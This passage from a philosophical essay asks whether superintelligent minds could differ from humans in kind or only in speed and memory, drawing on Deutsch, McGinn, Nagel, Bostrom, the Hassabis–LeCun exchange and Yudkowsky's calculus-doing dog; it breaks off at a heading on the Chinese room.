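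Deutsch thought the cat's genes were enough to explain its behavior. A wolf chasing a rabbit has to avoid trees it has never seen before, but its inherited program is sophisticated enough to do so without creating anything. Deutsch said the wolf isn't creative because the same program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. A dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself until it gets out, because it has no concept of making things worse temporarily to escape. People, by contrast, can sit around a campfire and make up a story about a wolf.

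This last argument doesn't work. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch says we can assume an AGI's program is deterministic, in which case an exact copy would also do the same thing in the same circumstances. He would still call the AGI a person. So he needs some other way to tell a very flexible inherited program from a slightly creative one. The dog example shows that some animals fail at certain tasks, but a limited explainer would too.

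### From computing anything to explaining anything

A remark by Deutsch in Patel's interview shows how little follows from the hardware argument. He guessed that someone could in principle program an ape with a full human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. He thought the ape's smaller memory would probably be enough, though he also thought that doing this would be highly immoral.

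An ordinary ape still can't understand quantum theory, because it doesn't have the program. Suppose that an alien has a better program for creating explanations than we do. If humans "can" understand the alien's ideas because our brains could run its program if someone installed it, then apes can understand quantum theory in the same sense. If apes can't, because what counts is the program they actually have, then we might be unable to understand the alien. We can't infer from the brain's universality which program it is running, or whether a better one exists.

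In his 2019 essay, Deutsch writes that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other. He concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory. This is correct if it means that a brain with enough extra memory could be made to carry out an AGI's computations. It doesn't follow that a human could arrive at the AGI's ideas by thinking in a human way, and Deutsch doesn't address this distinction.

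The claim that we are universal explainers needs its own evidence, and the best evidence is the record of science. Humans evolved on the African savannah and went on to explain quasars and the genetic code, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that our brains are suited only to life there. This record shows that we can explain a very wide range of things, but there may still be explicable things that we can't explain.

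Our ability to explain things might be limited without our noticing, as one of Deutsch's own examples illustrates. In the third century BCE, Archimedes invented a system for naming large numbers but restricted it unnecessarily, so it stopped at 1 followed by 800 million zeros. He then extended it and restricted it again. The first version covered any number most people would ever need, so they could have used it all their lives without noticing that it wasn't universal.

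Patel asked what could show that some interesting problems are insoluble. Deutsch said his view was a philosophical theory, which no experiment could refute. His argument for it is that anyone can declare anything impossible, so we shouldn't take such a claim seriously unless it comes with an explanation of why.

Mathematicians have an explanation of this sort for undecidable propositions, and Deutsch accepts it. But he doesn't think undecidability limits our understanding of physics. If the laws of nature contained a function that nobody could evaluate, we could call it *f*(*x*), study its properties and understand the laws that way, even though we couldn't make some predictions. He also mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. We couldn't solve many cases of it in the age of the universe. So, in his sense of the word, we can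 explain a problem without being able to work out the answer, and two universal explainers could differ greatly in how many answers they have.

Deutsch's demand for an explanation is fair, and there is at least the beginning of one. Human thinking depends on a particular program that evolution produced, and evolution has produced many other minds with limited reach. Deutsch can say that ours is the exception, but he can't yet say how it works. His maxim for judging theories of the mind is "if you can't program it, you haven't understood it," and by his own account nobody knows how to program an explainer. Until someone does, it's hard to see how anyone could be confident that the ability to explain doesn't come in degrees.

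In his review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist Howard Barnum (2012) argued that Deutsch's fallibilism, the view that even our best theories may well be false, undermines some of his sweeping conclusions, especially those about quantum theory. The same objection can be made against his thesis about explanation. The thesis is a bold conjecture of the kind Popper recommended, and the arguments for it so far are mostly arguments against giving up the search for explanations.

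### What Deutsch says about current AI

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was on stage at the publisher Axel Springer's Berlin headquarters. When his host asked about his favourite book, he named Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*. According to Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you*, the host then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

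Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...* quotes a test that Altman proposed. A future model, GPT-8, would work out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have long wanted in order to reconcile general relativity with quantum theory. It would also be able to say which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on that one. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

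Deutsch cares about the model's story as well as its answer. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", and that science starts with seeing a problem. This fits what he wrote about chatbots in 2011. If a program makes a joke, he wants to know whether the program or its designer created the knowledge in the joke, which the words alone can't show.

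In December 2025, Deutsch told Angus Colwell (*David Deutsch*, 2025) that AI researchers were "nowhere near" achieving AGI and that existing large language models were not the way to achieve it. He granted that the models can appear human, but compared this to people anthropomorphising their pets.

Since then, AI systems have produced mathematics that is hard to credit to their designers. For example, a model came up with the main ideas behind the new method for connecting a network, described in the last section. By Deutsch's 2011 test, the model created that knowledge.

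Deutsch could reply that a mathematical problem with a checkable answer is more like chess than like science, and that people chose the problem. He could then still deny that the model is a person, but he would have to accept that a program can create important new ideas without being a universal explainer, an intermediate level he had assumed didn't exist. If there are levels of creativity below ours, it is harder to rule out a level above.

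## The case that some truths lie beyond human minds in principle

Several philosophers think that the structure of the human mind permanently prevents us from grasping some truths. This is called cognitive closure, and Colin McGinn gives the standard definition in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is closed to a property or a theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it, so more time or paper wouldn't help. McGinn thinks that rats are closed to some things monkeys can grasp, and that monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron.

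McGinn calls a problem absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it, and relatively closed if some minds could solve it and others couldn't. Elementary arithmetic, for example, is closed to armadillos but not to people. Absolutely closed problems are compatible with the claim that minds differ only in speed and memory. But that claim would be false if another mind could grasp a truth that we could never grasp, however long we lived.

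### Fodor and Chomsky on built-in limits

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor used the term "epistemic boundedness" for limits on which beliefs a mind can entertain. He argued that anything able to learn must have some built-in structure, since things without it, such as bricks, don't learn. He found it hard to see how a theory of the mind could describe that structure without implying some limit on what the mind can believe.

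On Fodor's account, a mind that can't form a concept also can't form any belief that needs it. He thought that all our basic concepts are innate and that we get new ones only by combining them. We could combine them forever and may still never reach the concepts that true science needs, just as there are infinitely many finite decimals but none is exactly one third. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds other possible sources of limits, including a mind's syntax and its ability to come up with hypotheses.

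Michael Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, doubts that Aristotle was born with the building blocks for thinking about protons and computers, but his main objection is that a limit on how we represent the world needn't be a limit on what we can represent. An English speaker and a French speaker describe the same cat on the same mat in different words. One creature might locate a point with two coordinates and another by dividing space into smaller and smaller frames. Even if neither can use the other's method, both can find the point.

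This is a good objection to Fodor's inference, since some limits may be harmless. It doesn't show that all of them are, and Vlerick accepts that closure is possible. Being able to identify something also doesn't mean being able to explain it. Vlerick borrows the example of a colour-blind man who learns which objects are red by asking his wife. He can then sort them from the rest, but he still doesn't know what she sees when she looks at them.

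Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which humans can solve in principle, from mysteries, which we can't. Heredity was a problem even before scientists discovered DNA's structure, because they were capable of solving it. Chomsky thinks we have an innate "science-forming faculty" that makes some explanatory theories available to us and puts others out of reach. He doesn't claim to know exactly which open questions are mysteries.

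Chomsky bases this claim on an analogy with language. He holds that children learn their first language so easily because they are born with a universal grammar, which fits only some possible languages. Aliens might speak languages that no human child could learn in the ordinary way, and alien scientists might similarly have theories that we could never reach. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) also describes ordinary language use as "innovative without bounds", so he evidently thinks endless creativity is compatible with permanent limits.

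The analogy also suggests a way round such limits. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* mentions the linguist Andrea Moro's experiments on "impossible languages". In one, people learned invented rules that depended on counting words, such as always putting "not" in a fixed position. No known language has such rules, and a brain area important for grammar didn't respond to them as it did to normal ones. So people can sometimes learn by other means what a specialised faculty isn't built for, and the same might be true of science.

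### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel attacks the idea that everything real must be something we could conceive of. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* defines this idea more exactly as the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, someone who is "one of us" could conceive that it exists. "One of us" means someone whose mental capacities aren't significantly above or below Nagel's. Nagel attributed the idea to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can't make sense of a set of concepts that we couldn't translate into our own.

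Nagel describes people who stay at the mental level of nine-year-olds all their lives. They can talk and reason about many things, but they will never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. He then supposes that everyone on Earth is like this. There would still be truths that nobody could conceive, although nobody could give an example. If one of these people asked whether such truths existed, the answer would be yes, and a philosopher among them who called the question meaningless would be wrong.

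We can then imagine beings who are as far above us as we are above the nine-year-olds. They could correctly say that there are things we can't conceive. If those beings had never existed, the same things would still be true and we still couldn't conceive them.

Here too, we are closed off from a concept, and so from the facts that we could state only by using it. Nagel's argument shows that the idea of closure is coherent, and that our inability to give an example isn't evidence against it. It doesn't show that we are closed to anything, because it assumes that beings so far above us are possible, which is false if the reduction claim is true.

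Nagel's nine-year-olds are also a problem for the view that universality guarantees understanding. A nine-year-old can do the work of Turing's clerk, so with enough paper Nagel's people would be universal in the same sense as we are. A defender of the reduction claim has to say either that they would understand Gödel's theorem with enough time, or that they are below some other threshold. If there is another threshold, Turing's results don't show that we are above every such threshold.

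### McGinn on consciousness

McGinn goes further than the others by arguing that we cannot solve the particular problem of how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains this. He then argues that neither of the two ways we could look for P will lead us to it.

The first is introspection, through which we learn what pain is like but not how it depends on neurons. Introspection also gives us concepts of only the kinds of experience we have. Someone blind from birth can't grasp what it is like to see red, and none of us can grasp what echolocation is like for a bat. A general theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences, and McGinn thinks we couldn't understand that theory without grasping those experiences.

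The other is to study the brain. Our senses present things as laid out in space, and McGinn thinks that nothing spatial could make the link to consciousness intelligible. He says scientists form concepts of things they can't perceive by extending what they can perceive. We arrived at the concept of a molecule, for example, by thinking of ordinary objects on a much smaller scale. He also argues that we need only physical concepts to explain physical observations, so studying the brain will never give us a reason to introduce P.

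McGinn's argument has two weak points. Curved spacetime isn't much like a smaller version of anything we can see, so physicists seem able to stretch their concepts further than he allows. He also considers introspection and brain science separately. Scientists may never need P to explain physical data alone, but they can also record someone's brain while the person describes their experience, and then try to explain both sets of data together.

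McGinn thinks the explanation of consciousness is out of reach because we lack a concept it requires, but he doesn't think it has to be complicated. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, and he suspects that the theory of it is simpler than many theories we already have. Martin Rees, by contrast, suggests in Scientific American's *Is science infinite* that very complex systems such as our own brains may be the first to defeat us. Deutsch accused Rees of appealing to the supernatural, but McGinn denies that there is anything supernatural about P. The first principle in McGinn's *Mysterianism Revisited* is "Unknowability does not imply non-existence".

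McGinn says a large increase in general intelligence wouldn't remove the obstacle, because the obstacle isn't complexity. Our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still be baffled, as long as they formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. Many possible superintelligences would presumably be baffled too. To solve the problem, a mind would have to think about brains and experiences somewhat as we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. McGinn isn't sure that such a mind is possible. So even if he is right about us, the problem could be closed to every possible mind, in which case the reduction claim would survive.

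If such a mind is possible, it needn't be better than ours at everything. In "Too hard for our kind of mind", his London Review of Books review of McGinn, Fodor suggests that we may fail to understand consciousness because we aren't smart enough or because we're "smart in the wrong way". He adds that these may amount to the same thing, but the difference matters when comparing minds. McGinn suggests, following Chomsky, that what makes us good at physics may also make us bad at understanding consciousness. Another mind might have the opposite strengths. It would then differ from ours in more than speed and memory without being a quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

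### Understanding the question but not the answer

Daniel Dennett thought that Chomsky and Fodor had undermined their own position by stressing that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he asked why we couldn't then understand whichever series of sentences best explains consciousness or free will. Among all the possible books in short English sentences, one must contain the best explanation that English allows.

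Being able to parse every sentence in a book isn't enough to understand it, which weakens this reply. Most people can parse "every compact subspace of a Hausdorff space is closed" without knowing what it means. They can look up the terms, then the terms in the definitions, and for topology this eventually works. Fodor and Dennett disagree about whether it would work for every true theory. Writing one third with a fraction bar requires a new symbol, not just another combination of the old ones.

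Dennett also pointed out that monkeys aren't baffled by electrons, because they can't ask about them. We can ask how the brain produces consciousness, so we aren't in the monkey's position. Uriah Kriegel developed a related objection in 2003. He accepted that we may not know a problem's solution, or may not fully understand the problem. But he thought it incoherent to say that we understand a problem yet can't understand what would count as a solution.

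McGinn's 1989 paper offers material for a reply. The philosopher David Hume held that all our ideas are copies of what we have perceived. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but asks us to imagine a mind that does work that way. Such a mind couldn't conceive of atoms. It could still notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls when heated, and wonder why, even though the explanation involves molecules.

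Kriegel could say that such a mind only partly understands its own question. If so, we might only partly understand some of ours. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, a published reply to Kriegel, also rejects his objections. Even if he is right, his principle covers only the questions we can ask, and the truths in Nagel's argument may include many that we can't ask about.

### Theories that never make sense to us

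Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two senses of "understanding". In one sense, you understand part of the world if you have a coherent and accurate account of it. In the other, you understand a theory if you grasp it intuitively, whether or not it's true. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, is easy to grasp but false. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find that intuitive, but physicists can still use the equations to describe how particles behave.

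According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn shows at most that we'll never find the true theory of consciousness intuitive, and scientists might still discover it. This is a fair criticism of the passages where he appeals to how eerie or baffling the problem feels. Vlerick and Boudry also complain, as Dennett did, that he pays little attention to what brain scientists have learned.

But his 1989 argument is mainly about how we form concepts. He considers what would happen if God handed us P "on a plate", and concludes that we would no longer be mystified. So he thinks that we have trouble getting the concept, and that the theory would make sense to us if we had it. Vlerick and Boudry describe nearly the reverse, where we have the theory but it never makes sense to us. They have shown that this is possible, but they say they haven't shown the human mind to be open to everything.

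### Minds with tools

McGinn compared the limits of thought to those of the body: we walk easily, swim with some effort and can't fly. Vlerick answered that we do fly, in aeroplanes. He thinks Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn all make the mistake of judging what humans can know by what the unaided mind can do. Scientists work with instruments, mathematics, writing, colleagues and the results of earlier generations.

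The Conversation's *Human intelligence* gives the example of gravitational waves, which our senses can't detect but our instruments can. These instruments turn something we can't perceive into something we can, such as a curve on a screen, but someone still needs the concepts to make sense of the curve.

Vlerick gives a better example involving concepts. Immanuel Kant thought that people could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute. If this were true no matter what help people had, relativity would have been unthinkable. Einstein used mathematics to overcome this apparently built-in way of thinking, so tools can change how we reason as well as how much we can calculate. McGinn may therefore be wrong to assume that we'll never gain new ways of forming concepts.

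Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue in *The end of science?* that people can combine their mental tools in new ways without any fixed end. They conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should have to show that no possible combination of these tools would bring us closer to solving it.

Nobody could meet that demand, because nobody knows what tools people will invent. It's a reasonable demand to make of McGinn, who says that a particular problem is closed to us, but much less so of Nagel, who needs only the possibility that some truths are out of reach. An open-ended set of tools won't necessarily reach everything, and the same is true of Fodor's concepts. And if the tool is a mind that already has the missing concept, the people who consult it may benefit from the concept without ever grasping it.

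### Why universality doesn't settle the matter

None of these four philosophers says there is a computation humans can't carry out. Fodor was a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation, and he still thought our minds were bounded. So pointing out that a person with enough paper can run any program doesn't answer their arguments.

Suppose an alien has the concept of P and a Turing machine could reproduce its thinking. Given enough time, a person could work through the program by hand and write down the alien's explanation of consciousness. They would then have a symbol for P, but they might understand it no better than a clerk would understand binary digits he took for drawings of sticks and hoops.

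A defender of the reduction claim can reply that the person would work out the meaning from the patterns in the symbols. Michael Ventris did something like this in 1952, when he deciphered Linear B, a script from ancient Crete and mainland Greece, largely by studying how its signs were distributed. But the language turned out to be Greek, and many of the tablets recorded things like sheep and oil, for which Ventris already had the concepts. It's much less clear that patterns alone could supply a concept the reader has no way of forming.

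Universality does refute weaker arguments for closure. Deutsch's reply to Rees about speed and memory answers the claim that a theory is beyond us only because it's too long to remember or check. And a drastic enough change to our brains, like the one he imagined for an ape, might give us whatever concept we lack. McGinn could accept this, since he defines closure for a type of mind, and a person changed that much might no longer have our type of mind.

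Closure is therefore compatible with everything Turing proved, although nobody has established that we are closed to any truth that another mind could grasp. That lack of proof is enough reason to doubt that such truths exist, but the reduction claim is that there are none, which requires further argument.

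## Bostrom's answer: equal in principle, unequal in practice

Bostrom's practical-limits view is that minds that are equal in principle can differ so much in the time and resources they need that the gap amounts to a difference in kind. He doesn't claim that any truth is permanently closed to us. He makes the case briefly, on page 58 of *Superintelligence* and in endnote 14 (pages 271–272).

### Direct and indirect reach

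Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can solve as it is, from its indirect reach, which is what it could solve after first building better minds or tools. Chess at the level of the best programs is outside our direct reach, since no human can beat them, but well within our indirect reach, since humans wrote them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) says that it isn't particularly difficult to write a program far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever.

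Bostrom argues that a speed, collective or quality superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach. He therefore calls them equivalent "in a practically relevant sense" (p. 52). Humans today also have this indirect reach if we can eventually create any form of superintelligence. He adds that any of the three could create the others faster than we could create any of them.

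Someone who accepts the reduction claim may welcome this, because it means humanity could get any problem solved that a superintelligence could solve. But we might have the solution only as a chess player has a move suggested by a program, without knowing why it is good.

Bostrom finds direct reach harder to compare, since it depends on how fast one mind is and how clever the other is. Other things being equal, a speed superintelligence does best at long sequences of steps that must happen in order, and a collective superintelligence does best at tasks that its members can divide up or that benefit from many perspectives. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading group post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would.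 The post adds that it isn't obvious what multiplying a mind's quality by ten would mean.

Bostrom writes that quality superintelligence would be the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it could "grasp and solve" some problems that the other two forms, "for all practical purposes", could not solve directly. He expects these problems to have many interdependent parts, so nobody can solve and check them one part at a time. They might also require concepts too deep or complicated for present-day humans to discover or use well. He speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because the human brain is unsuited to it.

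Bostrom's main illustration is Marcel Proust, who wrote *In Search of Lost Time* in a cork-lined bedroom. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce anything as good. This is a reasonable point about collectives, but the reduction claim is about what one mind could do given a very long time, which is closer to speed superintelligence. A single hack with a million years to revise is a harder case, and Bostrom doesn't discuss it. He does say that a speed superintelligence could "perhaps" solve some of the problems that a collective can't.

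The history of science offers some evidence about collectives. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz reported counting the significant advances in four published lists. Between 1800 and 2000, advances per scientist fell by three or four orders of magnitude, and Goetz guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much. If so, thousands of times more scientists were making no more major advances than before. A physicist in the same discussion offered another explanation, that the easy discoveries come first. Early experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, needed little more than a flake and a few wires. Within a few years, a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless sheets without letting them touch in the wrong places. Goetz's figures fit Bostrom's view of collectives, but they would look much the same if the remaining problems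 had become harder.

### The person in note 14

Bostrom begins note 14 with the Church–Turing thesis. With unlimited memory and time, each of the three forms of superintelligence could simulate a Turing machine, so all three are computationally equivalent by this formal criterion, and an average human with unlimited time and scrap paper is equivalent to them too. Bostrom then sets the criterion aside because he is concerned with what these systems can achieve "with finite memory and in reasonable time", and there they differ enormously.

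Bostrom's example is a typical person with an IQ of 85. About one person in six scores lower. He thinks this person could learn to carry out the steps of a Turing machine, and that a gifted and docile chimpanzee might conceivably learn to do it too. But he presumes that, for all practical purposes, the person couldn't develop general relativity independently or win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

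Bostrom grants only that the person and the superintelligence can compute the same functions, not that the person would understand what the superintelligence understands. An effective method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, demands no insight, so the person's ability to run a Turing machine is not evidence that they could discover relativity.

The chimpanzee is a problem for the reduction claim. If it could follow the table of a universal machine, it would be above the threshold of universality, and the claim would imply that it differs from us only in speed and memory. A defender of the claim could object that the chimpanzee could do this only with a trainer to set everything up, but the person in note 14 also needs a teacher and an unlimited supply of paper.

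The pseudonymous writer niplav takes this further, arguing that in exactly the right circumstances a tulip could execute any program by growing in the right directions and knocking over the right things. niplav defends this setup by pointing out that we also put the human "in a room with unlimited pens and papers". A human needs much less help than a tulip, and a few people, like Turing, can work out the whole procedure for themselves. Universality doesn't guarantee this further ability, and most people don't have it.

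Bostrom's two examples, winning a Fields Medal and discovering general relativity, don't separate slowness from inability. Only mathematicians under forty can win a Fields Medal, so a slow enough genius would never get one. General relativity took Einstein about eight years, from 1907 to 1915. Someone who needed ten times as long would probably die before finishing, and a factor of ten is tiny compared with Aaronson's 10²⁰. If Bostrom means that a person who couldn't match these achievements is too slow, the difference is one of speed. If he means that the person would never succeed, however long they had, then "efficiency", his word for these differences, doesn't describe the problem very well. Deutsch would reject both readings and say that the person lacked the interest or the right ideas.

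### What "for all practical purposes" commits him to

Bostrom thinks some problems would take a lesser mind more time or memory than it will ever have. Whether he is right depends on the problem, the minds and the resources available, and the answer could change as technology improves.

Even the amount of scrap paper required is very large. On page 272, Bostrom gives a rough upper bound of 10¹⁵ bits for human memory, assuming one bit for each connection between neurons. A closely written page holds about 20,000 bits, so writing out that much memory would take fifty billion pages, a stack about 5,000 kilometres high. A clerk reading one page a minute would need about 95,000 years to look through it once.

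Aaronson's ceiling on computing power applies to machines with unlimited tape. Bostrom insists on finite memory, so the ceiling doesn't apply to his comparison. A machine with a fixed amount of memory is a finite automaton, and finite automata have no ceiling, because one with more states can always do something that a smaller one can't. People can add to their memory by writing on paper, but the supply of paper is finite too.

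In return, he gives up any claim that a superintelligence could compute a function we couldn't. He also doesn't rely on cognitive closure, although he sometimes comes close to it. In note 17 he suggests that we may be unable even to conceive of some problems that only a superintelligence could solve, much as Nagel's nine-year-olds couldn't conceive of general relativity. But he is careful to say that we "currently" lack the brains for this, and he never says that no amount of time would help.

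He also gives up a sharp boundary between kinds of mind. Slowdowns come in degrees, and nobody can say whether one becomes a difference in kind at a factor of a thousand, a million or 10²⁰. Someone who believes the reduction claim could accept everything Bostrom says about slowdowns and still insist that the difference is only one of amount. The two would then disagree only about the word "kind", since they would make the same predictions about what each mind could do.

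Being able to do something in principle is still useful. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to its end. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997. Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* describes this as knowing an unbounded solution while still being "47 years away from a bounded solution". It also argues that anyone who can't solve a problem even with infinite computing power certainly can't solve it with less. Universality ensures that being the wrong sort of machine will never be the reason people fail at a computable problem, but they can fail for many other reasons.

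### Is quality only speed?

The LessWrong reading group asked, based on note 14, how a quality superintelligence differs from a speed superintelligence. If people can solve every computable problem by running a Turing machine very slowly, a quality superintelligence seems to be just radically faster than we are. Participants replied that a person still has to choose which algorithm to run, that a better algorithm can abruptly shorten some tasks, and that people make too many mistakes to run a long algorithm reliably.

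Any advantage can be expressed as a ratio of times, so if we measure only time, every difference in quality will look like a difference in speed. But a mind that is merely faster should be faster by about the same factor at everything. The invented figures below compare an ordinary person with a copy who thinks a thousand times faster and with a mind that works differently.

| Task | Ordinary person | Same mind, 1,000 times faster | Different mind |
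|---|---|---|---|
| Read a novel | 10 hours | 36 seconds | 10 hours |
| Prove a hard theorem | 10 years | 4 days | 1 month |
| Find a theory that requires new mathematics | 1 trillion years | 1 billion years | 1 year |

The different mind is no faster than the person at reading, 120 times faster at proving the theorem and a trillion times faster at finding the theory. To match it on the last task through speed alone, the person would have to think a trillion times faster, far more than the other two tasks require. The obvious explanation for these uneven ratios is that the two minds use different methods.

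If any real minds differ like this, then two minds that can do the same things given enough time and memory need not differ only in speed and memory, and the reduction claim's fifth premise is false. A defender of the claim could reply that the person might learn the better method, which would close most of the gap. That is a good reply if people can learn the method.

Bostrom thinks that speed and quality are hard to separate in many AI systems. On page 72 he explains that a project with more computers could run more copies of an AI or run it faster, but that improving its quality this way is "less straightforward". He adds in note 12 to that passage (page 274) that the distinction is blurred in AI that isn't modelled on the brain.

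He doesn't explain why, but chess programs suggest a reason. A software copy of a brain would have the same thoughts sooner on a faster computer. A chess program can use the extra speed to examine more moves in the time it has and play better ones. Its opponent couldn't tell from the moves whether the program had a faster processor or a better way of judging positions. People also play better with an hour to think than with a minute, so the distinction between speed and quality isn't perfectly sharp for brains either.

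Memory is hard to separate from quality too. People can hold only four or five chunks of information in working memory. On page 60, Bostrom suggests that a mind with room for more might intuitively grasp relationships that we have to work out by "plodding calculation". He cites research on how people learn categories defined by logical rules, such as "red and square, or blue and not round". A category is harder to learn when the shortest statement of its rule is longer, and rules with only three or four terms are very difficult. A mind that could take in a rule with three hundred terms would seem much more insightful than us.

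Someone who holds the reduction claim can say that this is only a difference in memory. But "memory" can mean either how much a person can store or how much they can think about at once. Deutsch's remedy for a lack of memory was paper, and enough paper removes only the limit on storage.

The clearest way to isolate quality is to keep the hardware equal. On page 57 Bostrom imagines minds that have talents no human has, but no more computing power than a human brain. If such minds are possible, speed can't explain their advantage. Comparing minds on unequal hardware can give strange results. Bostrom mentions the physicist Seth Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a theoretical computer at the limits of physics, which could run a copy of a human brain about 4 × 10²⁹ times faster than the original. Even if a superintelligence were 10²⁰ times faster than us at everything, the copy would be four billion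 times faster still, until the superintelligence also ran on such a laptop.

### Hassabis and LeCun

In December 2025, two AI researchers had much the same disagreement in public. Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he called our apparent generality an illusion. He said, for example, that people are bad at chess because we can't explore the tree of possible moves fast enough and don't have enough memory to search it broadly.

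Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that "in the Turing Machine sense" a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines". He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

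LeCun granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper is universal, but said this is a hugely inefficient way to solve most problems. The Hans India's *Can AI Ever Match Humans?* quotes him objecting to the word "general" for human-level intelligence "because humans are extremely specialised". In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, doubted that brains are even approximately universal. They argued that even if brains are universal, limits on memory, time and attention let us handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

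LeCun and Bostrom both think that what a mind can do with limited resources matters more than what it could do without limits. But LeCun's chess example does little to support Bostrom's view, because it shows differences in speed and memory, which the reduction claim allows.

Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that the space of possible functions is so vast that we can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of it. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no answer for every string of fifty binary digits has to cover 2⁵⁰ strings. If the rule has no pattern, it can be recorded only as a list of 2⁵⁰ answers, which takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits, slightly more than Bostrom's upper bound for human memory. A mind with a million times as much memory could manage only about twenty more digits, because each extra digit doubles the list. So no physical mind is general in this sense, and the argument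 gives us no reason to expect a mind much better than ours. Almost all of these rules also have no pattern, and nobody would want to know them.

Hassabis claims more than Turing proved. A universal machine can compute anything computable if someone gives it the program, but a learner has to work out the program from data. His comparison is also a problem for the reduction claim. If brains and foundation models are both universal, the claim implies that they differ only in speed and memory. By the end of 2025, the models wrote much faster than people and had taken in far more text. Yet Hassabis's colleague Shane Legg said that month that AI agents able to handle many human cognitive tasks might arrive as early as 2028, so the models evidently still lacked something. A defender of the claim could say that they lacked the right kind of memory, such as the ability to keep learning from experience.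 But if "memory" includes that ability, it is no longer something a person can extend by buying paper.

### What the disagreement depends on

Bostrom and the believer in the reduction claim agree about what a person could compute with endless time and paper, and both accept that speed and memory can make a great difference. Whether a better mind could have something besides speed and memory depends partly on whether a person who works through its reasoning by hand comes to understand it. If they do, we could "grasp" a problem as a superintelligence does, but slowly. If they don't, a person could write down every step of a discovery and still not have made it in any useful sense.

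The person also needs a program to follow. Someone who could find the right one unaided, given enough time, would have a much better claim to equality with a superintelligence than someone who needed the superintelligence to supply it.

Even with the right program, the work might take more steps than the universe allows, or one slip in a million steps might ruin it. Someone who believes that the quality of a mind reduces to speed, memory and time can dismiss the first problem as a lack of time and the second as a lack of care, but only by imagining a person unlike any who has ever lived. How much this matters depends on how quickly the number of steps grows on the problems people care about, and on whether checking can catch the slips without much extra work.

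Some problems also have to be solved in time. A slow mind loses little by spending a thousand years on a proof, which will be just as good then, but if it takes that long to answer a rival's next move, it will have lost even if its answer would have been perfect.

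## Carrying out a computation versus understanding it

The fourth premise of the reduction claim is that anyone who carries out a program that reproduces a mind's thinking can do whatever that mind can do, including understanding. Aaronson needs a similar premise for the conjecture that a human could understand any AI if it ran slowly enough. Yudkowsky objected to that conjecture with an example about a dog.

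### A dog that does calculus

Mathematica is a computer program that does algebra and calculus. If you ask it for the integral of *x*², it gives *x*³/3. A Turing machine can run Mathematica, so a fast, immortal dog trained to follow a table of rules could too. Yudkowsky suggested that, by Aaronson's reasoning, this dog would be "intellectually expressive" enough to understand integral calculus. He added that he didn't know whether Aaronson meant to argue this way.

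The dog would write *x*³/3 without knowing that the answer is related to the area under a curve. It wouldn't know that the area under a graph of speed is the distance travelled, and its calculations wouldn't help it catch a ball. The same would be true of a person who followed the rules without knowing what the symbols meant.

One weakness of this example is that Mathematica arguably doesn't understand calculus either, so perhaps the dog lacks understanding only because the program does too. But we can instead give the dog a program that simulates a good calculus teacher. The dog will then fill pages with clear lessons and patient answers to pupils' questions, and it still won't be able to understand them.

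Aaronson could reply that the conjecture is about reasonably intelligent humans, who could read the lessons and learn from them. They could learn calculus this way, but they would understand it because they can learn from a teacher. The Church–Turing thesis, which Aaronson gave as the basis for the conjecture, isn't about learning, and the human has no advantage over the dog in following the table.

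### Who understands in the Chinese room

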